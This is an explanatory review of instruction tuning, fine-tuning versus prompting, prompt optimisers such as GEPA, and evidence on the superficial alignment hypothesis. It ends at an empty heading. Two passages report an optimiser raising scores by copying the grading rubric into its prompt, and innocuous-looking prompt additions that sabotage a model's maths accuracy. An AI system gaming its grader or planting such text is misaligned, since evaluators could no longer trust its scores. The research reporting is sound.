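# Does Instruction Tuning Make Language Models Do What Was Asked? Evaluation on Generation and Dialogue Tasks, and When to Fine-Tune

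## What instruction tuning is and how it differs from fine-tuning for one task

Instruction tuning is a stage of training that teaches a large language model to follow requests written in ordinary language, rather than just continue the text it receives. Developers collect many kinds of request, pair each with a good response, and train the model on the pairs so that it can also handle requests it was not trained on. The method took shape around 2021 and is now standard practice. Its success is hard to measure, especially when the task is to write something or hold a conversation. A developer who is unhappy with the result has to choose between wording the request better and training the model further on examples of the task.

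### From continuing text to answering requests

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. In pretraining, developers run the model over trillions of tokens, largely from the web, and adjust its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make the token that actually followed more probable. The result is called a base model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) points out that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions.

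The OpenAI researcher Jan Leike gave Kahn (2022) an example in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*. If someone types "Please explain the moon landing to a six-year old" into GPT-3, a base model, it may well continue with a request to explain climate change to a six-year-old, then one about the big bang. This is a reasonable continuation, since the prompt could easily come from a list of similar requests. A tuned model instead tells the story of Apollo 11 in simple words.

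Even without tuning, the base model often has the knowledge to answer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows how Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base completes "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It names George W. Bush immediately, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, a tuned model, gives the name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

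The first step from one to the other is supervised training on pairs of request and response. People write the responses, or a language model generates them; in the Self-Instruct method, a model produces the pairs for its own training. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) gives the loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, for whole responses. Broken down into single tokens, each conditioned on the instruction and on everything before it, as *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025) describes, it reads:

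$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{n_i} \log p_\theta\left(y_{i,t} \mid x_i,\, y_{i,1},\dots,y_{i,t-1}\right)$$

Here x_i is the i-th request, y_{i,t} is the t-th of the n_i tokens in its response, and θ is the model's weights. A response token adds about 0.69 to the loss if the model gives it a probability of one half, and about 4.6 if the probability is one in a hundred, so training most strongly corrects the model on tokens it was unlikely to write.

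Pretraining and supervised tuning use the same kind of loss, but pretraining applies it to every token in the text, while supervised tuning counts only the output tokens (*Foundations of Large Language Models*, 2025). The model therefore reads the request but isn't trained to write one. Special markers separate the user's messages from the model's and from any standing instructions that the developer puts at the top (the system prompt). In a conversation of several turns, developers can count all of the model's replies in the loss, or only the last one, with everything earlier serving as context.

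Imitation of this kind trains the model on one good response per request and never on a worse one, so developers add training that compares whole responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank several responses to the same request. A second model, the reward model, learns to score responses so that the probability that people prefer response a to response b equals σ(r_a − r_b), where r is the score and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The developers then adjust the language model towards responses that score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains on pairs of chosen and rejected responses. Where a fixed rule can check the output, the rule can replace the reward model. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines this method as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

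Current models usually go through several of these stages, so a test of a commercial assistant covers all of them at once. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents one such sequence in full, with supervised training followed by DPO and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Together these stages took about nine of the roughly 56 days needed for the 32-billion-parameter model. The team also trained a variant by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, with no supervised stage. Recipes have since become more varied. Lambert describes developers who train separate specialist models, sometimes more than ten, and then distil them into one.

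Ettinger and colleagues included instruction data in the later part of Olmo 3's base training to prepare the model for later training. The gap between the base and tuned versions of such a model doesn't measure the full effect of training on instructions, because the base version has already been trained on some.

### FLAN and InstructGPT

In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) defined instruction tuning as fine-tuning on a collection of datasets described by instructions. They took a base model with 137 billion parameters and rewrote 62 research datasets as instructions, with ten hand-written templates for each. They sorted the datasets into twelve clusters by type of task and tested each model on a cluster left out of its training. For example, the model tested on judging whether one sentence follows from another had not been tuned on any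 dataset for that task. With no examples in the prompt, the tuned model, FLAN, beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets.

When Wei and colleagues removed the instructions and trained on bare inputs and outputs, performance on unseen tasks fell well below FLAN's, so practice on many tasks does not explain the whole gain. But FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven tasks phrased as finishing a sentence or paragraph, perhaps because pretraining already teaches such tasks. In models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, instruction tuning made results on unseen tasks worse.

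Later work by Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI removed that second limit. They used requests that customers had sent, including generation, summarisation, dialogue and question answering. They hired 40 contractors to write model responses and to rank four to nine outputs per prompt, then trained GPT-3 with supervised learning and RLHF to produce InstructGPT. The contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had examples in its prompt. They also preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

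OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) reports that this training used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining, and suggests that it "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. The choice of data also mattered. Ouyang and colleagues trained versions of GPT-3 on FLAN's datasets and on a similar collection called T0. These versions did slightly worse on customers' requests than GPT-3 with supervised training on the contractors' responses alone. They concluded that public research datasets do not reflect how people use these models. The result is an early sign that high scores on tasks with an answer key are a poor guide to how well a model handles open-ended writing.

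### Prompting a tuned model or training it further

The terminology is inconsistent. Any further training of a pretrained model is called fine-tuning, so instruction tuning is itself a kind of fine-tuning, and *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues, 2024) uses the two terms interchangeably. It also uses "SFT" for training that adjusts all the weights, while most authors use it for supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI's guide for developers, *Model optimization*, calls the starting point of fine-tuning a "base model", although the models it lists, such as GPT-4.1, have already been instruction-tuned.

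Most developers start from a model that someone else has already tuned on instructions, so they choose between prompting it and training it further on one task or style, rather than between instruction tuning and fine-tuning. From here on, "fine-tuning" alone means that further training. It can use the same loss given above, but its data covers a single task instead of many, and its aim is to do that task well rather than to handle any new request.

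The main options are these:

| Option | What the developer supplies | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | A description of the task and its constraints (length, tone, required content) | The prompt |
| Examples in the prompt | A few inputs with good outputs | The prompt |
| Retrieved documents | Text with facts the model lacks, often found by a search when the request arrives | The prompt |
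| Supervised fine-tuning | A training set of inputs and good outputs for the task | The weights |
| Low-rank adapters (LoRA) | The same training set | A small set of added weights |
| Reinforcement learning | Inputs and a way of scoring outputs | The weights, or an adapter |

Low-rank adapters reduce the number of parameters trained during fine-tuning. The original weight matrix W stays fixed, and training adjusts only a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a correction of rank 8, training adjusts about 65,000 parameters instead of 16.8 million.

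Developers can combine these options, and they usually begin with the prompt. According to OpenAI's guide, improving the prompt may be enough. Fine-tuning lets a developer use more examples than fit into one request, shorten the prompt, keep sensitive data out of it, or make a smaller, cheaper model good enough at one task. The guide also lists "correcting instruction-following failures" among the uses of supervised fine-tuning, which implies that tuned models sometimes fail to follow clear instructions.

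OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning platform. New users can no longer join, and existing customers can start training jobs only until January 6, 2027, according to an email quoted in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a thread on the company's developer forum. Anyone can still train models with public weights, such as Olmo 3.

### What the user wants, what the instruction says and what the output does

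A developer needs a test to choose among these options, but good tests of writing and conversation are hard to build. Unlike a sum, the moon-landing request has many acceptable answers that share hardly a sentence, so an evaluator learns very little by comparing a response with a reference answer. Careful readers also disagree. The contractors who produced the training data for Ouyang and colleagues agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

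Whether a model "did what was asked" is hard to judge partly because the phrase can refer to three separate things: the intent, the instruction and the output. Suppose a parent sends the moon-landing request at bedtime, intending to get something true that takes two minutes to read aloud. The instruction contains only a topic and an audience, and the output is the text the model returns. A four-page story in short, simple words follows the instruction but misses the intent, which the parent can fix by mentioning bedtime. A paragraph about "trans-lunar injection" is the model's failure, because it doesn't suit the audience named in the instruction. An evaluator who sees only the instruction and the output can detect the jargon but has to guess whether the parent wanted a bedtime story. OpenAI's contractors were in that position whenever they judged responses to requests that customers had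 written.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured how much models fill in what a prompt leaves out. They call a prompt underspecified when it omits essential requirements, allowing several valid but inconsistent behaviours. Their example is a travel assistant whose prompt covers tone and topics in detail but not whether to remind people about visas. They wrote 60 plausible requirements for three tasks (travel advice, explaining code and describing products), wrote prompts that each stated only some of them, and checked the outputs against both the stated and unstated requirements.

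Leaving a requirement out of the prompt lowered the rate at which models met it by 22.6% on average. Yet in 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. They did better on unstated formatting requirements (70.7%) than on conditional ones, such as a warning about the weather (22.9%). When a new version of a model came out, Yang and colleagues found large drops in compliance almost twice as often for unstated requirements as for stated ones. A developer who likes a prompt's results on one model may therefore be relying on a default that the next version lacks.

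Gupta, Jiao and colleagues (2022) warn in *InstructDial* that tuned models may ignore an instruction and still score well, because the rest of the input reveals the task.

Following instructions is harder in conversation. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) notes, citing earlier work in linguistics, that underspecification is common in human language. People often say a little, look at the reply and then add what was missing, so the instruction is spread over several turns. The model's own replies also become part of its input, so a wrong guess in the second turn is still there in the sixth. Evaluation is harder too, because a scripted user cannot react to what the model has just written, and a real user will not repeat the same conversation exactly.

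One view is that a good written instruction is enough to get the intended output, and that a developer who gets poor results should state the requirements better. A second view is that instruction tuning mostly changes the form of answers, while knowledge and ability come from pretraining. This is close to what researchers call the superficial alignment hypothesis. A third view is that some behaviour can't be put into words, so a model has to learn it from examples of the task.

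## The view that a good written instruction is enough

If a travel assistant doesn't mention visas when it should, its developer can add a sentence to the prompt telling it to do so. People who think a good instruction is enough expect most failures to be like this one, where training on hundreds of examples would be a roundabout way to convey a one-line instruction.

### The advantages of text

A developer can change an instruction and see the effect within minutes, at almost no cost. Anyone who reads the language can check the instruction, including an editor or lawyer who knows how the product should behave but couldn't learn anything from the model's weights.

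Even Kyle Corbitt, who headed the fine-tuning company OpenPipe, advised developers in a 2024 talk to start with prompting, according to a summary by the conference organiser AI Engineer. He argued that a new product has few users, so its developers can afford a higher cost per request, and that they still need to change its behaviour quickly. Fine-tuning becomes attractive later, when the model usually does the task but now and then breaks the format or misses an instruction.

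Some requirements are easier to show than to describe, but a prompt can hold examples too. With prompt caching, the provider stores the part of a prompt that stays the same and charges less to reuse it. In August 2024, the programmer Simon Willison quoted Alex Albert of Anthropic, who called a prompt with many cached examples an alternative to a fine-tuned model, at almost no extra cost or delay.

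A written instruction can also be reused after the model it was written for is retired. When OpenAI retires a model, every fine-tuned version of it stops working on the same day. OpenAI also set November 30, 2026 as the date it would close its store of reusable prompts, but customers only had to copy the text into their own code.

Finding the right wording can still take many attempts. Prompt optimisation gives that work to a program.

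### How GEPA rewrites a prompt

A prompt optimiser leaves the model's weights Θ alone and searches for the prompt Π with the highest expected score:

$$\Pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\Pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,m)}\left[\mu\big(\Phi(x;\Pi,\Theta),\,m\big)\right]$$

Here Φ is the system that runs the prompt, x is an input, m is the information the evaluator needs to judge the output (such as a reference answer or a rubric), and μ is a score from 0 to 1. A rollout is one run of the system on one input, including the scoring. Rollouts cost money, so the optimiser gets a fixed number of them.

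MIPROv2, a widely used optimiser from 2024, tries combinations of instructions and examples and uses the scores so far to estimate which combination to try next. It learns from numbers alone, and a score of zero gives no hint of what went wrong. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, introduced an optimiser that also uses written feedback. Its name stands for Genetic-Pareto, and it works as follows:

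1. Split the training examples into a feedback set and a selection set, and start a pool that contains only the original prompt.
2. Pick a prompt from the pool and run it on a small batch from the feedback set, keeping a trace of the model's reasoning, its tool calls and its outputs.
3. Score each output and collect any text that explains the score, such as a compiler's error message or the rubric items that the output failed.
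4. Show a model the current prompt, the traces and the feedback, and ask it to work out what went wrong and write a better prompt.
5. Run the new prompt on the same batch. If it scores no better, drop it. If it does, score it on the whole selection set and add it to the pool.
6. Repeat until the rollouts run out, then return the prompt with the best average on the selection set.

The "Pareto" part is the choice in step 2. An optimiser that always revises its best prompt tends to get stuck refining one idea. GEPA records which prompts score highest on each selection example, and picks prompts that lead on more examples more often. Suppose prompt A is best on three of four examples and prompt B on the fourth. GEPA revises A three times in four and B once in four, so it keeps whatever B does well. A third prompt that comes second on every example is never picked, even if its average is higher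 than B's. On four tasks, this rule gave an average gain of 12.4 points over the original prompt, against 6.1 for always revising the best one.

The resulting prompts are readable. One of the systems that Agrawal and colleagues optimised answers questions by searching for documents twice. The original prompt for writing the second search query was a single line naming the inputs and the output. GEPA turned it into a page of advice. One rule, which a person could have written and can delete, is to search for the whole region when the question is about the region but the first search found the population of a small parish.

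### The comparison with reinforcement learning

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. GRPO samples several responses to the same input, scores them, and adjusts the model's weights to make responses that score above the group's average more likely. Both methods started from Qwen3 8B, a small open-weight model. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts per task and trained low-rank adapters. Training all the weights gave a similar result.

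| Task | What the system has to do | Original prompt | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Answer questions using several documents | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| HoVer | Find the documents needed to check a claim | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| IFBench | Meet constraints that a program can check | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| PUPA | Get help from an outside model without revealing private details | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
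| AIME-2025 | Solve competition mathematics problems | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| LiveBench-Math | Solve mathematics problems | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| Average | | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 |

The headline result is that GEPA beats GRPO by 6 percentage points on average and by up to 20, with up to 35 times fewer rollouts. Almost all of the average gain comes from HotpotQA and HoVer, the two tasks that depend on searching for documents. On the other four, GEPA leads by less than one point on average, and on AIME it trails by six. The factor of 35 comes from IFBench, where GEPA reached its best prompt after 678 rollouts. Its full searches used 3,936 rollouts on average, about a sixth of GRPO's number.

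On OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA only with other prompt optimisers. GEPA raised the average score by 12.2 points, and MIPROv2 raised it by 5.6. Prompts that GEPA had developed on Qwen3 8B added 9.0 points on GPT-4.1 mini without any changes. This is good evidence that the prompts are portable, since the two models come from different companies.

None of the six tasks is open-ended writing or dialogue. PUPA is the closest, because its inputs are users' requests to an assistant. IFBench responses are text, but they are scored only on whether they meet the constraints, so a dull response can get full marks. The comparison therefore shows that a written instruction can beat training when a developer can say exactly what counts as success and the model mainly lacks a good procedure. It doesn't show whether a prompt can produce the right tone in a condolence letter.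 GEPA can use people's written comments on each response as feedback, which would suit such a task, but someone has to write the comments and turn them into scores.

### When the search helps and when it stalls

Later studies make GEPA's average look less typical. In *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six optimisation methods on systems that chain several model calls. They ran each method three times on each of four tasks, using Claude Haiku. In 49% of the 72 runs, the model scored lower than it did without optimisation. On one task, though, all six methods helped, by up to 6.8 points.

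Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, offer an explanation for this unevenness. An optimiser can only choose well if good and bad prompts get visibly different scores. Suppose it tries N prompts, samples M responses from each, and prompt n succeeds with probability p_n. For a single input, the expected variance of the measured scores is

$$\frac{1}{M}\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)\operatorname{avg}\big[p_n(1-p_n)\big] \;+\; \operatorname{avg}\big[(p_n-\bar p)^2\big]$$

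Here avg is the average over the N prompts, and p̄ is their average success probability. The first term is noise from random variation in the responses, and the second is the real difference between prompts. If two prompts succeed 50% and 60% of the time, then with eight responses each, the noise term is 0.0153 and the real difference is 0.0025, so the worse prompt will often look better. With 128 responses each, the noise falls to about 0.001, and the optimiser can usually identify the better prompt.

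Gao and colleagues measured both terms with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. On IFBench the prompts differed more than the responses did, and prompt optimisation worked. On AIME the responses differed more, and neither their own optimiser nor GEPA improved the score. Adding training problems made this worse, because prompts that helped with some problems hurt on others and the differences between prompts cancelled out. They got better results by training on only two AIME problems, chosen because the prompts differed most on them.

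This probably matters for writing as well. A tool that only writes product descriptions is like IFBench in that one good rule should improve most outputs. A general chat assistant gets requests with opposite needs, such as brevity in one and detail in another, so there may be no standing instruction that is best for all of them.

Optimising the prompt helps stronger models less. In *Compile as Hypothesis*, Yang and Li (2026) tested four kinds of prompt optimiser on the reasoning model qwen3.8-flash and found no significant improvement in accuracy. They argue that a model can fall short because it lacks knowledge, runs out of room for its output, or misreads the required format or instructions, and that a better prompt can fix only the last of these. On 190 graduate-level science questions, GEPA's method ran for 28 rounds without accepting a new prompt. Most of their tests had definite answers,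 and their three business-style tasks used only 20 test examples each, too few to reveal a small gain. In an additional set that included summarisation and creative writing, the optimised prompt often scored higher than the unoptimised one. Writing may leave more room for improvement, or higher scores may be easier to get from the models that graded it.

Yang and Li found direct evidence that an optimiser can raise its score by fitting the prompt to the grader. On a financial analysis task with gpt-6, GEPA raised the score from 0.70 to 0.84. The new prompt included a section of style rules, inferred from the feedback, that reproduced parts of the scoring rubric. Removing that section lowered the score to 0.81, so 0.03 of the 0.14 gain came from matching the rubric. The scorer here was a fixed program. For a story or a chat reply, it would usually be another model, and the optimiser would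 fit the prompt to that model's preferences in the same way.

Optimising a prompt can also reduce variety. *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) reports that Qwen3 8B, playing noughts and crosses, produced 96 different games out of 200 with its original prompt and only six with GEPA's, while its play improved modestly. The lost variety matters little in a game player but would matter a lot in a model that writes bedtime stories.

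Overall scores can rise even as new failures appear. Zhou and Cheng (2026), in *What Should the Reflector See?*, compared nine ways of choosing what the rewriting model reads. When it read only failures, the average score across five datasets rose by 8.0 points, mostly because of one mathematics test. On IFBench, the share of constraints met rose from 30.0% to 32.3%, but 19% of the responses that had met every constraint now missed at least one. On graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell by 3.1 points.

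It isn't clear how much GEPA's reading of traces contributes. *Simplicity Goes Far* (Chen, 2026) tests a simpler method without it, which shows a model a few random examples, asks it for a prompt, scores the result and keeps the best. On GPT-4.1 mini, this method matched GEPA's average over the same six tasks with 55% fewer rollouts, although GEPA kept a six-point lead on HotpotQA. The average cost per task, including the final test, was $7.70 for the simpler method and $11.34 for GEPA. These small sums support the claim that prompting is cheap.

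In *Reinforced Agent* (2026), GEPA lengthened a hand-written prompt from 358 to 1,599 tokens and added 1.5 points on one measure and 2.8 on another. But the developer then pays for the extra tokens with every request, at a lower rate if the provider caches them.

The evidence on portability is mixed too. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (Gong and Wen, 2026) analysed about 20,000 prompt revisions by three optimisers, including GEPA and MIPROv2. A prompt that improved results on one benchmark often failed to do so on another, and changing the model didn't fix this. Agrawal and colleagues moved their prompts between models but kept the task the same, which is easier.

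A readable prompt can also have effects that nobody would guess from reading it, so even clear wording has to be tested. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to find harmless-looking additions that lower the score. Remarks about honey and the length of the Nile, placed around an unchanged formatting rule, cut GPT-5 mini's accuracy on AIME from 76% to 10%. Most responses ended with the formatting rule's placeholder instead of an answer.

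### Instructions written for each request

All these optimisers produce a single prompt. If requests differ too much for one prompt, a model can write a new instruction for each request as it arrives. *Learning to Ask May Be Better Than Learning to Answer* describes a system in which one model, trained by GRPO, writes instructions for a second, unchanged model to carry out. The instructions raised a measure of answer quality on HotpotQA by 11.0 points and the retrieval of relevant documents on HoVer by 7.3, but hardly helped with mathematics. The approach combines prompting with training, since the developer still trains a model, though not the one that answers. It keeps one advantage of prompting, since a person can read the instruction behind any answer.

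### OpenAI's withdrawal from fine-tuning

The best-known commercial evidence for this view is OpenAI's decision to close its self-serve fine-tuning platform. According to OpenAI's timeline, organisations that had never used the platform could no longer start training jobs from May 7, 2026. On July 2, the company also excluded those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start jobs until January 6, 2027.

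On January 14, 2027, OpenAI will retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions, along with every model fine-tuned from them. A customer who fine-tunes GPT-4.1 on the last permitted day can use the resulting model for about a week.

OpenAI gave its reasons for ending self-serve fine-tuning in an email to developers, though not in the public timeline. Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, quotes the email, which describes newer models such as GPT-5.5 as "much better at following instructions and formats than prior models". OpenAI adds that prompting is now cheaper and faster, and that it sees fewer uses that require fine-tuning. NeuralTrust's *Is fine-tuning cheaper than prompting?* quotes the same passage.

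The explanation is plausible, and it fits Yang and Li's finding that strong models leave little for a better prompt to fix. But it comes from a company that sells access to the newer models, and the quoted passage includes no test results. Demand may also have fallen because of which models customers could train. OpenAI's guide lists only the GPT-4.1 family for supervised fine-tuning on text and o4-mini for reinforcement learning, so for some time customers had been choosing between prompting a new model and training an old one. Many would pick the new model even if training still worked well. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one developer complains about this narrow choice and another guesses that the company is short of computing power. These explanations are speculative, but OpenAI could have had both business and technical reasons.

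OpenAI's stated reason also covers only instructions and formats. When OpenAI introduced fine-tuning for GPT-4o in 2024, it promoted the service for changing the tone and structure of responses, and claimed a large effect in areas "from coding to creative writing". In its current guide, OpenAI still recommends training on pairs of better and worse responses to give chat messages the right tone and style. These uses matter most for writing and conversation, and OpenAI did not say in the email whether a prompt now handles them as well as fine-tuning does.

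Sawers also quotes Rinat Abdullin, the founder of an AI consultancy, who says fine-tuning works but takes too much time and money and carries too much risk compared with the alternatives. Laurie Voss of the software company Arize, also quoted by Sawers, says a few companies with their own machine learning teams, such as the makers of the coding tool Cursor, train models more than ever, while most developers work on prompts, tools and tests.

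Developers who want to fine-tune still have several options. Sawers reports that in May 2026 Google offered fine-tuning for Gemini through Vertex AI, and Amazon offered it for Anthropic's Claude through Bedrock. Together AI's *Together Post-Training* advertises supervised and reinforcement training of open-weight models including Qwen, GLM and Kimi. A developer who trains one of these can keep the resulting weights, so no provider can retire the model.

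## The view that instruction tuning mainly teaches the form of an answer

A better prompt can't give a model an ability it lacks. On the second view, instruction tuning can't add many abilities either, because it mostly changes the form of answers.

### LIMA and the superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) named this idea the superficial alignment hypothesis, where "alignment" covers both instruction tuning and RLHF. The hypothesis is that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and alignment teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. On the web, a question may be followed by a good answer, a joke or another question. Under the hypothesis, tuning makes the model give the good answer, and a small set of examples should be enough for that.

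To test this, Zhou and colleagues trained a base model, the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, on 1,000 request-response pairs. They took 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit and wrote most of the others themselves, keeping the requests varied and the style of the responses uniform. Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with others on 300 requests. They judged its response at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time, and at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, 65% of the time. LIMA also tended to beat a LLaMA of the same size trained on 52,000 examples.

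Adding a few training examples also improved LIMA's conversation and structured text. LIMA was first trained without any dialogue, and it failed on 15 of 42 turns in ten live conversations. After the team added 30 example conversations, it failed on one of 46 turns. An early version also had difficulty with requests that specified the structure of the answer. After the team added six examples with such constraints, it could write a marketing plan with the five parts requested, although none of the examples was a marketing plan.

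The team graded these small tests itself, and the 43% includes ties, so people still preferred GPT-4 most of the time. But the hypothesis complicates evaluation, because a base model often doesn't answer a request at all, and anything that gets it to answer will produce a large gain. That gain alone can't show that the model has learned to read instructions. To show that, an evaluator also needs to compare the tuned model with one that has learned what answers look like without learning from the instructions.

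### Training on instructions without their meaning

Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, trained T5 models with 770 million parameters on 756 tasks and tested them on 119 others. Each task had a written definition and a few solved examples. In one experiment, they removed the meaning from the definitions by reducing those for classification tasks to a list of the permitted labels and deleting those for most other tasks, including writing tasks. In another, they kept the definitions but trained on misleading examples, which had the right format and the wrong answers.

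Most results are Rouge-L scores, which are based on the longest series of words an output shares, in the same order, with a reference answer. The untuned model scored 22. Models trained on either kind of damaged instruction scored about 46, close to the score of models trained on the original instructions. Correct examples gave a slight advantage only with 200 or more training items per task.

Much of the gain came from learning which outputs were allowed. On classification tasks, a program that picked a permitted label at random was right 42.6% of the time. Training the model on a single item per task raised its accuracy from 12.8% to 43%, and the share of its outputs that were permitted labels from 27% to 97%. With 200 items per task, accuracy rose to 52%, so the model did learn more than the format. A model can also score below its ability because it gives answers in the wrong form. The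 instruction-tuned model T0 scored 34%, worse than guessing, but 51% when Kung and Peng restricted its output to permitted labels.

The experiments show less than the paper's title suggests. Kung and Peng damaged the definitions or the examples, but not both at once, so a model without a definition could still work out the task from two correct examples. All the models did worse when given misleading examples at test time, so they were using the examples.

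Applying the result directly to today's much larger models would be a mistake. Kung and Peng tested no model above 7 billion parameters, and their own test of Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA tuned on 52,000 varied requests, is evidence against it. Without the task definition, Alpaca's Rouge-L score on writing tasks fell from 44.4 to 34.8. Alpaca's training resembles that of current assistants more closely than T5's does. Later tests check more directly whether the instruction matters by varying the one given to an already trained model.

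### Training on responses alone

Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, used a method called response tuning, which has the same loss as instruction tuning but leaves the request x_i empty. The model learns what good responses look like but is never shown which request each one answers.

They applied response tuning to Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B with LIMA's data. An LLM judge then compared each model's responses with those of the same model after ordinary instruction tuning, so a 50% win rate would mean equal quality. Response-tuned Llama won 43.3% of its comparisons, and base Llama won 2.4%. The figures for OLMo were 43.7% and 4.7%.

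Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the base model already matches responses to requests, but gives every good response too low a probability to write it. To check this, they drew two pairs at random, (x, y) and (x′, y′), and tested whether

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) > p_\theta(y' \mid x)$$

The base Llama assigned the right response a higher probability than the wrong one 80.4% of the time, slightly more often than the instruction-tuned version (77.4%). If someone asks for a tiramisu recipe, the base model may assign a much higher probability to a recipe than to a poem, but an even higher one to a second request for a recipe. Response tuning raises the probability of both recipes and poems, so the recipe becomes the most likely of the three.

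The training responses need not even have the right form. A Llama model trained only on poems won 22.9% of comparisons and could answer ordinary questions in prose, though one trained only on chess games won 2.1% and produced almost nothing but chess. Hewitt and colleagues also tried replacing training with three hand-written rules, which made stopping more likely as the response got longer, penalised repeated words, and changed the probabilities of 15 words. This version won 24.4%. They advise anyone who adapts a model to one task to test it as they would a general chatbot, because it may well behave like one on other inputs.

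An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, repeated the experiment with newer models and human raters, who found 90% of the responses from a response-tuned Gemma 2 9B acceptable. But response tuning did worse than instruction tuning on InFoBench, which splits each request into separate constraints. Llama 3.1 8B met 69% of the constraints after response tuning and 77% after instruction tuning. One request asked for exam questions, each followed by keywords separated by semicolons. The response-tuned model put the keywords first and separated them with commas.

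That difference grows when a request has several constraints. If the model met each of five constraints independently, the response-tuned version would meet all five 16% of the time and the instruction-tuned version 27%. A judge who asks only whether a response is acceptable can easily miss this. Training on responses alone seems to be enough to produce a sensible answer, but pairing them with instructions helps the model follow the details of a request.

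Neither study included a model above 9 billion parameters. An and colleagues found a smaller gap between the two methods at 9 billion parameters than at 2 billion, so very large base models may need even less help. But developers now put instruction data into pretraining, as Olmo 3's did, so a base model that follows instructions after response tuning may already have been trained on instruction-response pairs. Hewitt and colleagues used OLMo-7B partly because its developers had not intentionally included such data in pretraining. Neither study examined the reinforcement learning that current assistants also go through, which can reward them for meeting constraints.

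### What tuning fails to add

Ghosh and colleagues found little useful new knowledge in tuned models. For each token in a tuned model's response, they gave the base model the preceding text and checked how highly it ranked that token. When they trained only low-rank adapters, the two models mostly agreed and differed mainly in the first 5% of each sentence, in words such as "However". Using up to 326 times as much data did not noticeably improve GPT-4's ratings of the responses, including those for factual accuracy.

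Training all the weights changed the models more, but often for the worse. Models trained with adapters on 1,000 examples gave more factual and useful responses than models fully trained on 326,000. In a sample of false or unhelpful phrases, experts traced 87% of those from fully trained models to tuning examples about similar concepts, compared with 13.9% for models with adapters. When asked what causes the northern lights, one model described where to see them because its training data contained that answer. Models trained on LIMA's long responses also tended to keep writing after they had run out of facts. Shortening the training responses reduced this.

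Ghosh and colleagues studied supervised tuning on public data, without DPO or RLHF, and only in single-turn exchanges. They accept that training for a particular domain might teach new skills.

Later comparisons also suggest that tuning helps partly by making models better at expressing an ability. In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026), instruction tuning raised OLMo 2's scores on explicit questions about a story by up to 52.4 points. It did not improve scores on an implicit measure of the same ability, and the smallest model's score fell from 88.5% to 78.0%.

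In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) compared base and tuned models with up to a trillion parameters. They allowed 20 attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was correct. On 500 mathematics problems, tuning raised a small Llama model from 29.0% to 67.2%, but the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 only from 93.8% to 94.2%. With a different grading program, the base version of Kimi scored slightly higher. These results suggest that large base models can already solve the problems. They don't show that tuning is unnecessary, because users normally want one good answer, and the base models' different sampling method may have helped them.

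Instruction tuning may change more than the form of an answer. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal states of six base models and their tuned versions. For statements containing a negation, the probes distinguished true from false almost perfectly in every model. Several base models still answered badly, and tuning corrected them. When the models had to judge whether a person or an AI had written a German text, the probes again did well, but tuning made the answers worse on average.

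This partly fits the hypothesis, because the model had the information before tuning. But tuning determined whether the model used it to answer correctly, which matters more than style. Laubrock also found that the change extended beyond the last layers of the network. *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026) cites earlier evidence that tuning adjusts the attention mechanism to pick up relationships relevant to the instruction, which suggests more than a change of format.

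### Gains that continue with more data

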